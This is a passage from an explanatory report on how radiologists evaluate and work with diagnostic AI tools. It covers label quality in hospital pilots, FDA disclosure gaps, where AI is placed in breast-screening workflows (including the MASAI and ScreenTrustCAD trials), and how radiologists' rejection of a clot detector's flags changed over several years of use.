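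| Brain-tumour outlining | Precise tumour volumes | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Further exploration |
| Mammogram diagnosis | More accurate diagnosis, less time on normal images | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | More accurate diagnosis, less time spent hesitating | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after one year | 0.88 | Biopsy where available, mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |

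None of the five tools met expectations. The brain-tumour tool failed most visibly. When the managers projected its outlines on a screen, Vivian (all names are pseudonyms) called them "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The bone-age tool often disagreed with the hospital's pediatric radiologists, and one manager wondered whether the algorithm had learned a different standard from theirs. In the mammogram pilot, the software and the radiologist were each wrong in many cases. The ultrasound tool looked likely to slow doctors down, because they had to draw a box around each lesion in two views before the software could analyse it.

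The researchers give less detail about how the chest tool performed, but they report that the managers changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many patients would move up the queue, and it shows that a ground truth can depend on what a hospital wants the tool to do.

Lebovitz and colleagues publish no scores from the pilots, so it is hard to judge how far short the tools fell. In a later article for business readers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), they say more mildly that "several" of the five tools did extremely poorly.

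The hospital's pilots also tested both breast tools against weaker labels than the developers had used. The developers had biopsies or a year of follow-up, whereas Urbanside relied on one radiologist's judgment for most cases. When a tool trained on biopsy results disagrees with a single radiologist, the radiologist may be the one who is wrong. Savannah, a manager in breast imaging, pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was a mistake.

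### Know-what and know-how

Before the pilots, the managers had mainly asked who made the labels. Nadia said she would trust the bone-age tool more if she knew that experienced pediatric radiologists, rather than college students, had labelled its images. According to the researchers' table, pediatric radiologists had labelled them, but the managers had trouble finding this out.

After the pilots, they asked how the labellers had worked. Their worst surprise came when Lola found that the radiologists in the mammogram tool developer's study had not looked at patients' earlier images, an omission that the researchers say would count as malpractice in ordinary work. The developers had designed the study this way so that the radiologists and the software would judge from the same evidence.

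Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the answer recorded in a label, such as "malignant" or "11 years 8 months". Know-how is the practices experts use to reach and check an answer. A breast radiologist, for example, compares this year's mammogram with older ones, reads the patient's history, orders an ultrasound if the picture is unclear and perhaps asks a colleague. The label omits all of this work. The researchers argue that developers judge tools by know-what, while professions judge their members largely by know-how, because the right answer is so often unavailable.

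The managers also came to doubt the work of their own radiologists, which they were comparing with the tools' output. When they examined the outlines their neuroradiologist had drawn for the brain-tumour pilot, they found patchy areas and began to argue about how each of them would have drawn the borders. There were several standards for doing so, and each gave a different outline. Nadia admitted she had no idea how consistent the hospital's bone-age readings were, either between radiologists or when one radiologist read the same image twice.

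The distinction between know-what and know-how is useful, but it doesn't mean a tool has to work the way an expert does. A biopsy result is also know-what, and a tool that predicts biopsy results well is valuable however it works. Know-how matters most where the label is an expert's opinion, because an expert who skips the usual checks will produce worse labels.

The researchers give two different accounts of what went wrong with the mammogram tool. The 2021 article lists biopsies as the source of its labels. In the 2023 article, Lebovitz and colleagues write that a panel of radiologists created the labels by looking at a single mammogram. One possible explanation is that the panel's readings were used to compare radiologists with the tool, not to label the images. The labels may then have been sound but the comparison unfair, since the radiologists, whom the tool beat by 0.11 on the AUC,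 had to work without earlier images. That would be a reason to doubt that the tool beats radiologists, but not to doubt the tool itself, as bad labels would be.

### Why three tools went forward anyway

The managers decided to explore further the three tools whose labels were based purely on expert opinion, while the two whose labels were backed by biopsies stalled. Label quality did not determine which tools they pursued, even after months of argument about it.

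The managers compared each tool with what they already had. Vivian thought the current way of measuring brain tumours was "horrible", so even a flawed tool could be an improvement. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. Leslie could accept some false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent patients. The department chair's earlier approval of the tool also helped. For the breast tools, the managers could not find a benefit large enough to justify the risk of new errors and extra costs. According to the 2023 article, they decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new mammogram tool with better labels.

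Disappointing results made the managers start investigating. Here too, missing explanations were not the deciding factor. The managers wanted to see inside the "black box", and Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations could help, for example by revealing that a tool relies on different parts of the image each time. But the researchers add that no explanation of a result can make up for poor labels.

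### What radiologists say they want to know

Radiologists who only use the tools also care about where the labels came from. For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, and 47 of its 105 members replied. The researchers asked what information would help them decide how far to trust an AI assessment. The figures are for respondents who said the information would help to a high or somewhat high degree.

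| Information | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning after installation | 83% |
| Which training data the developers used | 77% |
| How people labelled the training data | 74% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

Radiologists were as likely to want to know about the labels as to want an explanation of the individual score. In written comments, some said their trust would depend on evidence from their own clinic. One wrote that "you need to test the system on your own material first", and others wanted tests on the mammography machines they used.

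Some respondents disagreed. One said this was not really a radiologist's task, since few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms that produce an MRI image either. Another saw no need to examine such details once a technology had been approved. This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody has checked the labels before approval.

Nearly half of the Swedish respondents had never used AI at work, so they were partly guessing what they would need. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Between May 2023 and January 2024, the radiologists rated out of 10 how much confidence different kinds of evidence would give them. Tests on local data had the highest average rating, 9.3, ahead of agreement with national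 screening guidelines at 8.8. Vendors' internal analyses had the lowest, 5.8, though opinions varied widely. All 17 radiologists came from one department and 13 were still residents, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap between the ratings for local tests and vendors' analyses is large, and it fits what the managers at Urbanside learned from their pilots.

Goh and colleagues interviewed ten radiologists in late 2024. One said that the software mistook the after-effects of surgery and radiotherapy for cancer. A hospital that sees many such patients would have more false alarms than it would expect from the vendor's figures, and a local test might catch this.

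Local tests are hard to do well, despite the radiologists' enthusiasm for them. At the cancer rate in the American screening data, a hospital would need 10,000 mammograms to find 50 cancers. If the tool caught 43 of them, its sensitivity would be 86 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 93 per cent. The hospital would also have to wait a year or more to learn which of the apparently healthy women had cancer. Urbanside's shortcut of asking one radiologist is understandable, but it brings back the problem the pilot should solve.

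### What vendors and regulators disclose

In their 2023 article, Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask the vendor about the ground truth and then check the answer by searching technical documents for "ground truth" or "label". They say the FDA's website has this information for regulated medical tools.

Experts often can't tell from public documents how a tool's labels were made. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) searched the FDA summaries of 98 radiology tools for detection, diagnosis or triage, along with the companies' product pages and any papers listed there. For 56 of the tools, they found nothing about how the developers had defined the ground truth. Another 27 summaries mentioned experts but not their qualifications. Only seven tools had labels from biopsies. No developer had published the instructions given to the people who marked the images.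 Those instructions matter because two careful radiologists with different rules for what counts as a nodule will produce different labels.

FDA clearance is only a limited substitute for this information. Most AI devices reach the American market because the company shows they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier product, which they may resemble only loosely. Youssef and colleagues traced a group of breast-cancer tools back to software that detects broken bones.

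More recent reviews describe similar gaps. Of the 691 summaries in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 43 gave an AUC and only 43 gave a positive predictive value. Of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 28 per cent had testing or validation data online, compared with under 2 per cent of earlier ones. But the newer devices were less likely to have a supporting peer-reviewed paper.

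Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (2026). Fewer than one in five had documents that mentioned prospective validation, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. About 56 per cent gave what the reviewers counted as specific information about the algorithm, but that could be just the words "deep learning", from which a buyer learns nothing about the labels.

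*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that 1,227 FDA summaries average 11.3 pages, so the problem isn't that they are too short. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that such documents can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders little they can use, though they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. A hospital can ask the vendor directly, and Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to treat reluctance to answer as a serious warning.

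### When better labels exist, and when they matter less

Ground truth for cancer often doesn't depend on somebody's opinion, as it did in the Urbanside study. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, published in 2021, found that half of 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging used a definitive standard, most often the examination of tissue under a microscope. For other tasks, a tool's results can be checked against a better scan. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, researchers compared the results of software that looks for injuries on chest X-rays with the same patients' CT scans, which show much more than an X-ray does.

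Developers can also put some of the missing know-how into the labels. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes a tool from Moscow whose labels came from two radiologists who had the patients' records, earlier mammograms and any biopsies from the following 12 months. This is close to what the Urbanside managers wanted. Every cancer label had to be confirmed by a tissue sample, but the benign labels rested on agreement between the two radiologists, so a cancer both missed could still count as a healthy case.

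No biopsy can establish bone age, the border of a brain tumour or breast density, which is the proportion of dense tissue in the breast. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2024), two experienced radiologists disagreed about the density category in 50 of 122 examinations, and the researchers left those 50 out of the test. The software's score therefore comes only from examinations on which the radiologists agreed, which are probably easier than the full range a hospital has to assess.

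An answer key based on expert opinion also has a more basic flaw if the tool being tested helps to set it. A 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study comparing radiologists with commercial software on X-rays of cats and dogs, objects that the study defined the correct answer by majority opinion and gave the software a vote.

If a clinical trial shows that patients do better when doctors use a tool, a hospital has much less reason to worry about how the developer labelled the training images. Breast screening has trials of this kind, including the large Swedish MASAI trial, but most other uses of diagnostic AI do not. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. They looked for registrations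 through links on the FDA's pages, so they probably missed some. Even a good trial applies to a particular version of a product, used by particular radiologists on particular patients, so a hospital with different machines or a different population would still have reason to run its own test.

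## How does the AI's place in breast screening change the way radiologists read?

The point at which AI software enters the reading process affects what radiologists look at, how closely they look, and how much weight they give to an unexplained result. Breast-screening programmes have used similar software at very different points in that process. They also learn later which women had cancer, so their results are easier to judge than those of most field studies.

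### Two readers and an arbitrator

In many European countries two readers judge each mammogram, which is called double reading. Each decides whether to recall the woman, meaning to call her back for further tests. In the United States one radiologist usually reads alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*

A second reader finds a few cancers that the first missed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one in every 2,300. To find that one extra cancer, radiologists have to read all 2,300 women's mammograms twice, and many countries don't have enough radiologists. The UK has 30 per cent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial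 intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting settles the case. This step is called arbitration, and the rules for it vary. One of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied arbitrates only disagreements, while the other also reviews cases that both readers want to recall.

Programmes also differ on whether the second reader can see the first reader's assessment. In the Swedish region of Skåne they can, but in Denmark second readers traditionally work blind.

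An invented example shows why blind reading might matter. Suppose each of two readers misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only four of the 100. If the second reader always copies the first, both will miss the same 20, and the second reading will find no more cancers. Real readers fall in between, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to see.

### Where the software can go

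Software can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, join them as a third reader, or sort the mammograms before anyone reads them. It can also mark suspicious areas in any of these roles. Researchers have studied four such arrangements in some detail.

| Position | Setting | What the software does | When radiologists see its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader for low-risk cases | Danish hospital, 2022–2023 | Replaces one radiologist if it gives a low score | From the start |
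| Third reader | Stockholm hospital, 2021–2022 | Can send a case to the consensus meeting | At the meeting |
| Second reader | Two London centres, test on past mammograms | Replaces the second radiologist | At arbitration |
| Triage and marks | Skåne, Sweden, 2021–2022 | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | Score from the start, marks at the end |

Using AI as a third reader keeps the radiologists' reading blind. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), for example, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software added its highest-risk cases to the consensus meeting. Most programmes want AI because it can reduce the number of readings radiologists do, which the other three positions achieve but this one does not.

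### When the first reader's name gives the answer away

*Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* (Galsgaard and Buch, 2025) describes five radiologists at a hospital north of Copenhagen who were getting used to the first of these positions. The researchers interviewed them and shadowed them for two to three hours at a time in 2022 and 2023. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and labelled suspicious areas with words such as "calcium".

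If a mammogram's score was low, the software counted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. If the two disagreed, another radiologist looked at the case. Mammograms with medium or high scores still went to two radiologists, who could consult the software, and a third radiologist settled disagreements.

The reading was still formally blind because the second reader could not open the first reader's assessment, but the screen displayed the first reader's name. When every first reader was a colleague, the name gave no clue about the patient. Now the software was the first reader for patients with low scores and a colleague was the first reader for those with medium or high scores, so the second reader could infer the score range from the name.

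Theta (the researchers use Greek letters as pseudonyms), who had nine years of screening experience, could not avoid noticing the other reader's name. Theta read more carefully if it was a colleague's, looking for whatever was wrong, but if it was the software's, Theta was "zooming in on NT-AI's [narrow-task AI's] markings, checking for errors there", instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. Theta objected that two readers who influence each other no longer give two independent opinions.

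The scores also made Theta more likely to recall a woman with a middling score, even when nothing in the images justified it, but Theta found it easy to overrule a low score and recall the woman. Both habits lead to more recalls. A radiologist may consider an unnecessary recall safer than a missed cancer, which can have legal as well as medical consequences.

Theta's colleagues used the same software differently. Eta thought of it as a kind of colleague and felt there were three readers instead of two. Two radiologists had once overlooked a cancer in a woman's right breast, although the software had flagged the area. They recalled her only because they had noticed something else in the same breast, and Eta found a large cancerous lump when the woman came in. Eta now rechecks every flagged area and spends much more time on each image.

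Sigma felt reassured when the software was the first reader and considered it "much safer than the junior radiologist readers". Tau, who had more than 30 years' experience, often ignored the software because it slowed the work down. Tau also feared that radiologists would end up serving the machine while remaining responsible for its decisions.

All five had the same unexplained scores and marks, so opacity alone cannot explain why they responded so differently, just as it could not at Urbanside. The arrangement affected them more uniformly, because even a radiologist who never looked at a mark would see the first reader's name. At Urbanside, the breast radiologists saw no output from the software until they had finished their own reading.

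Galsgaard and Buch do not report recall rates, so it is unclear whether the department as a whole recalled more women. One reason to doubt that it did is a news item listed with Svantesson's *Trial results surpass expectations* (2025), which reports that radiologists in Denmark had fewer false positives when they used AI. Theta may have been unusual, or may have remembered the extra recalls better than the ones the software helped to avoid.

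### Skipping the marks, or studying them

The anthropologist Perle Møhl spent five months watching radiologists in a Danish screening service that had recently adopted AI, and describes them in *When AI meets radiologists*, published by the University of Helsinki. As in Galsgaard and Buch's study, a single experienced radiologist reviewed the mammograms that the software rated low-risk. None of the three researchers names the hospital, and few Danish departments were using such tools, so the two studies may be of the same place.

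The software's marks were clearest on the last screen of the workflow. A few radiologists told Møhl that they ignored the marks, and she saw them skip that screen. Others, including some of the most experienced, found the marks distracting but spent extra time on them, comparing the software's results with their own reading and trying to work out what it regularly missed or misread.

Radiologists could explain some of the software's errors without knowing how it worked. A mammogram flattens the breast into two dimensions, so harmless cysts and blood vessels that overlap can look like one growth. Radiologists compare a view from the side with a view from above to tell overlapping tissue from a real growth. According to Møhl, the software analysed each view separately. It also had no access to earlier mammograms, while radiologists scrolled through several years of images to see whether a spot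 was growing. A radiologist who knows these two weaknesses has a good idea of which of the software's marks to doubt, even though it gives no reasons for them.

Ocquidant, Licoppe and Gaglio (2026), in *Ways to detect breast cancer with AI-based decision-support devices*, distinguish three styles of use, based on a year and a half of video recordings of radiologists reading mammograms with AI:

- In separated use, the radiologist leads the whole reading and treats the software's advice as something to confirm or reject, which leaves little room for doubt.
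- In intertwined use, the radiologist keeps the two readings independent, sets their own authority aside for a while, and weighs one reading against the other at the end.
- In merged use, the radiologist brings the software's results in from the beginning, and it becomes hard to tell which judgment came from where.

The researchers argue that each style gives the work a different focus. In merged use, the main task becomes assessing the software's advice, as in Theta's reading of low-risk mammograms. Eta's sense of having a third reader is closer to intertwined use, although Eta also went back to the marks.

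Their conference abstract does not report how common each style was or which found the most cancers. It also attributes the styles to radiologists, but the Danish case suggests that the hospital partly decides which style they use. Theta wanted two readings but could not keep them independent once the software's name appeared on the screen. Merged use is much harder when a hospital withholds the AI's result until the radiologist has finished reading.

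### Which mammograms trainees get to read

Giving low-risk mammograms to the software and one experienced radiologist also changes what trainee radiologists see. In the service Møhl observed, trainees were first readers only for mammograms with medium or high scores. Some senior radiologists worried that trainees would not learn what ordinary healthy breasts look like. Most of the mammograms the trainees read turned out to be normal, but the software had scored them as more suspicious than the rest.

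Galsgaard and Buch report almost the opposite worry, that juniors were losing practice because the software handled most cases. Omega, the head of department, found this after a year and then limited the software to low-risk mammograms so that trainees could work on more complex ones. But the article also says the software had this limit from the beginning, so it is unclear what Omega changed.

Both studies describe concerns, but neither tested whether trainees had become worse at reading mammograms. A hospital could add some low-risk mammograms to their training, but a senior colleague would have to check their readings, which would use up some of the time the software had saved.

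### What consensus meetings do with a flag from the software

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm, provides data on how radiologists treat the software's opinion compared with a colleague's. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and a commercial detection tool read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, the case went to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists could see the software's result.

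Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined the decisions made at the meetings about 5,489 mammograms flagged among 54,991 women. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found per flagged mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22% of recalled) | 10 |
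| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

A mammogram that only one radiologist had flagged was three times as likely to lead to a recall as one that only the software had flagged. Yet 22 per cent of the women recalled after a flag from the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone.

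That comparison exaggerates the software's advantage, because a meeting that accepts only the software's most convincing flags will find cancer in a large share of those it accepts. The number of cancers per 1,000 flagged mammograms avoids this problem, and it was about twice as high for the software's flags. But the figures are based on 19 and nine cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

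The cases with two flags are stronger evidence. When two radiologists had flagged a mammogram and the software had not, the meeting recalled 57 per cent of the women. When one radiologist and the software had flagged it, the meeting recalled only 39 per cent. Yet there were 61 cancers among the mammograms flagged by one radiologist and the software, compared with nine among almost the same number flagged by two radiologists. The meetings gave more weight to a second radiologist's flag than to the software's, although agreement between the software and a radiologist was a far better sign of cancer.

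The radiologists may still have had good reason to hesitate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the lower recall rate might not reflect mistrust, because the mammograms that only the software flagged may "contain image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist". Two radiologists had already read each of these mammograms and flagged nothing. The software can mark a suspicious area but can't describe what is wrong with it, as a colleague at the meeting could when pointing to a distortion.

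Opacity in use could therefore matter more here than in many other settings, because the people at the meeting have to judge a sign that perhaps none of them can see. The trial did not test whether an explanation could have made the sign visible.

The table also leaves out any cancers missed at the meetings, which ended without a recall for 1,800 of the women whom only the software had flagged and 1,595 of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. The researchers planned to count the cancers that appeared later in both groups. Until they do, it is unclear whether caution about the software's flags was a mistake or spared women needless tests. At least some of those flags were important. AuntMinnie reproduces a mammogram that only the software had flagged, from a 55-year-old woman whose 9 mm invasive cancer had already spread to a lymph node.

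### When arbitrators overrule a correct result

Warren and colleagues took past mammograms, mostly from 2016, from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They used records from the following 39 months to see who had developed cancer, information that was missing in Stockholm. They compared the original pair of human readers with a pair in which Google's software replaced the second reader. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, and 8,732 cases needed arbitration under the centres' own rules.

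Twenty-two readers arbitrated these cases in pairs. Eighteen were radiologists and four were specialist radiographers, and only one had used AI before. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms first, then saw the first reader's notes and the software's version of the images, which had boxes around suspicious areas but no scores or reasons.

The records covered more than three years, so the researchers could count two groups of cancers that the original screening had missed. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, often because the woman notices symptoms. Next-round cancers show up at the next screening, three years later. The table shows what share of each group the two pairs caught.

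| | Two humans, before arbitration | Human and software, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and software, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the software caught more than twice as many of these cancers. Arbitration removed most of the advantage. Counting all cancers, sensitivity ended up at 49.2 per cent with the software and 48.0 per cent without, and specificity was also nearly the same. (Sensitivity is low because the count includes cancers that may have been barely visible, or not visible at all, at the time.)

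The arbitrators overruled the software in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were diagnosed before the next screening round (interval cancers), and 52 were found at that next round.

Many of the 93 were less clear-cut than they sound. The researchers knew exactly where the cancer was in 84 of the cases. In 36, the software had flagged the right woman but put its boxes in the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined such a box and found healthy tissue was right about the box and wrong about the woman. In 20 others, the software had marked the cancer along with other areas that were not cancer. In 24 cases it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and these are the hardest to excuse. (The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software had located only one.)

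Earlier mammograms may have influenced the arbitrators. Three-quarters of the 93 cases had them, compared with about half of all the cases sent to arbitration by the pair that included the software. An arbitrator who saw no change since the previous screening would feel safer rejecting the result, especially knowing that the software had not analysed the older images. Warren and colleagues also suggest that readers may have been unable to see why the software recommended a recall. They propose better explanations, a confidence value for each box and fewer false boxes, but they tested none of these.

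An explanation probably wouldn't have helped much for the 36 women whose scans the AI marked in the wrong place, because it would have given reasons to suspect healthy tissue. It might have helped more in the 24 cases with a single correct mark.

The arbitrators' scepticism was also useful. The software flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them, about 25 for every mistaken override. They wrongly accepted the software's flags for the other 817. Accepting every flag would have caught the 93 cancers, but it would also have brought the 2,307 healthy women back for tests.

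Using the AI as second reader also moved work from screening to arbitration. Human screening readings fell by 46 per cent, after the researchers allowed for mammograms the software could not process. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a companion study with more mammograms, found a similar pattern, with 60.3 per cent more arbitration readings. Total reading time still fell, but the remaining work included more of the hardest cases.

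The arbitrators' decisions did not affect anyone's treatment, and most of the arbitrators were new to AI. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the software. Readers who had learned over several years which of its flags were right might treat it differently.

### A score before the reading, marks after it

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested another arrangement. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. In the AI-supported group, Transpara, a commercial product, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores below 10, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total.

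In the trial, radiologists saw the software's suspicion score on the work list and next to the image, so they knew it before they began reading. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were instructed to switch the marks on only at the end of the reading. They were also instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

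Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they wanted to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and look harder when they know that it is fairly likely. This bias is very close to the effect Theta complained about in Denmark.

The score contained useful information. Earlier studies of the same software found that 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected by screening had a score of 10. If that was also true in the trial, radiologists found cancer in nearly 80 of every 1,000 high-scoring mammograms and in fewer than one of every 1,000 others.

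Radiologists' expectations can change how they read mammograms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) compared readings of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34 per cent in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but flagged 59 per cent when they read them as a test set. They caught more of the cancers (84 per cent, up from 64) but also flagged a third of the healthy women, compared with 4 per cent in ordinary screening. With AI support they flagged 46 per cent, which avoided 69 false alarms but missed 23 cancers that readers without AI had flagged. Whether such a bias is beneficial depends on how good the software's scores are and how readers respond to them.

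In MASAI, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false positives hardly differed (772 and 765), and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups, whereas arbitration had increased sharply in the London study.

The trial's final results appeared in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI-supported screening not be appreciably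 worse.

Radiologists found far more cancers with the software than without it, but they did not simply obey it. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in its top risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. Taken alone, that figure could wrongly suggest that they distrusted the tool.

The software's position may not explain all of the difference from Stockholm, where, according to AuntMinnie, replacing one radiologist with software increased cancer detection by only 4 per cent compared with two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues think that the arrangement may explain their larger gain, but they note that the two trials used different software. The trials also differed in their radiologists, design and instructions on whom to recall. To isolate the effect of position, a trial would have to test the same software in two places in the same programme,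 and none of these studies did so.

The gain also seems to have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 for the remaining women, a proportionally much wider gap. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more. However, the detection rate also fell in the group without AI, from about 5.1 to 4.6 per 1,000. Learning to use AI cannot explain that drop, so some of the apparent improvement is probably due to chance.

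### The reader who is left alone

For most women in MASAI's AI group, only one radiologist read the mammogram, knowing that the software had not rated it high-risk. If the software gives a cancer a low score, no second radiologist can catch it, and the first has less reason to search hard. The trial's sensitivity shows that this risk was worth taking on average, but the risk may be larger for some kinds of cancer. Invasive lobular cancers, for example, can be subtle on a mammogram, and radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study did not find that these cancers get low scores.

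Capio S:t Göran, the hospital that ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial, now uses AI in routine screening. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) studied the risks of doing so there in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*. Among the risks were the pressure on a single reader who knows that no other radiologist will catch the software's mistakes, and the possibility that the software's performance might deteriorate. A screening programme with two human readers on every mammogram can notice such a decline when the software starts to disagree with both of them, but a programme with only one has to rely on that radiologist's doubts, on regular audits, or on cancers that appear months or years later.

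## Does disagreement with a tool fade over years of use?

The fieldwork at Urbanside lasted ten months, which is too short to show whether radiologists who doubt a tool keep doubting it. Doubt can last, since the hospital's breast radiologists had learned to dismiss their software after years of false marks. But in another American hospital system, radiologists rejected far fewer of a tool's positive results in its second year than in its first.

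### A clot detector at eight sites

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studies software that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The researchers collected 117,063 scans from May 2012 to August 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites switched the software on at different dates between August 2019 and July 2022. For 53,880 of the later scans, the researchers could compare the software's answer with the radiologist's report.

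The software gives a yes-or-no answer. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey label. Apart from the heat map, the software doesn't explain its flags. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software served mainly as a check during reading.

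Staggered starting dates can help researchers separate the effect of software from other changes over time. If diagnoses rise in the same months at a site that has just switched the software on and at a site still waiting for it, the software is probably not the cause. The comparison is weaker here because the three largest sites, with three-quarters of the scans, all started within 12 days of each other in 2019, a few months before Covid disrupted hospitals. Only the five smaller sites started later. The researchers have so far published averages from before and after the rollout, and leave estimates of cause and effect to future work.

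The design is even less useful for studying disagreement, because radiologists at a site without the software have no AI results to disagree with. The researchers could get a baseline by running the software on the older scans and checking how often its results differ from the readings of radiologists who never saw them.

### Agreement on most scans

On average, radiologists agreed with the software in 84 per cent of cases when it flagged a clot and in 97 per cent when it did not. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. The difference may have a simpler explanation, based on the share of all scans in each category (see table).

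| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Software flags nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected about 940 of the software's flags and reported a clot in about 850 scans it had not flagged. The two counts are similar, but the percentages of flagged and unflagged results they overrode differ because clots are rare, so far more scans were unflagged than flagged.

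High agreement does not show that the software changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the software flags 90 of them along with 18 healthy patients. A perfect radiologist who never looked at the software would agree with 90 of its 108 flags (83 per cent) and 882 of its 892 negative results (99 per cent), very close to the two real percentages.

Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the software's flags in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they reported a clot in 2 to 3 per cent of the cases the software had not flagged.

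### How much radiologists differ from one another

Individual radiologists differed widely from the average. In the first year, the radiologists who disagreed most (the 95th percentile) rejected about 65 per cent of flags. Their rejection rate fell to 30 per cent by year two, then rose to about 50 per cent by year five. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20 per cent to rejecting none. The researchers suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgment.

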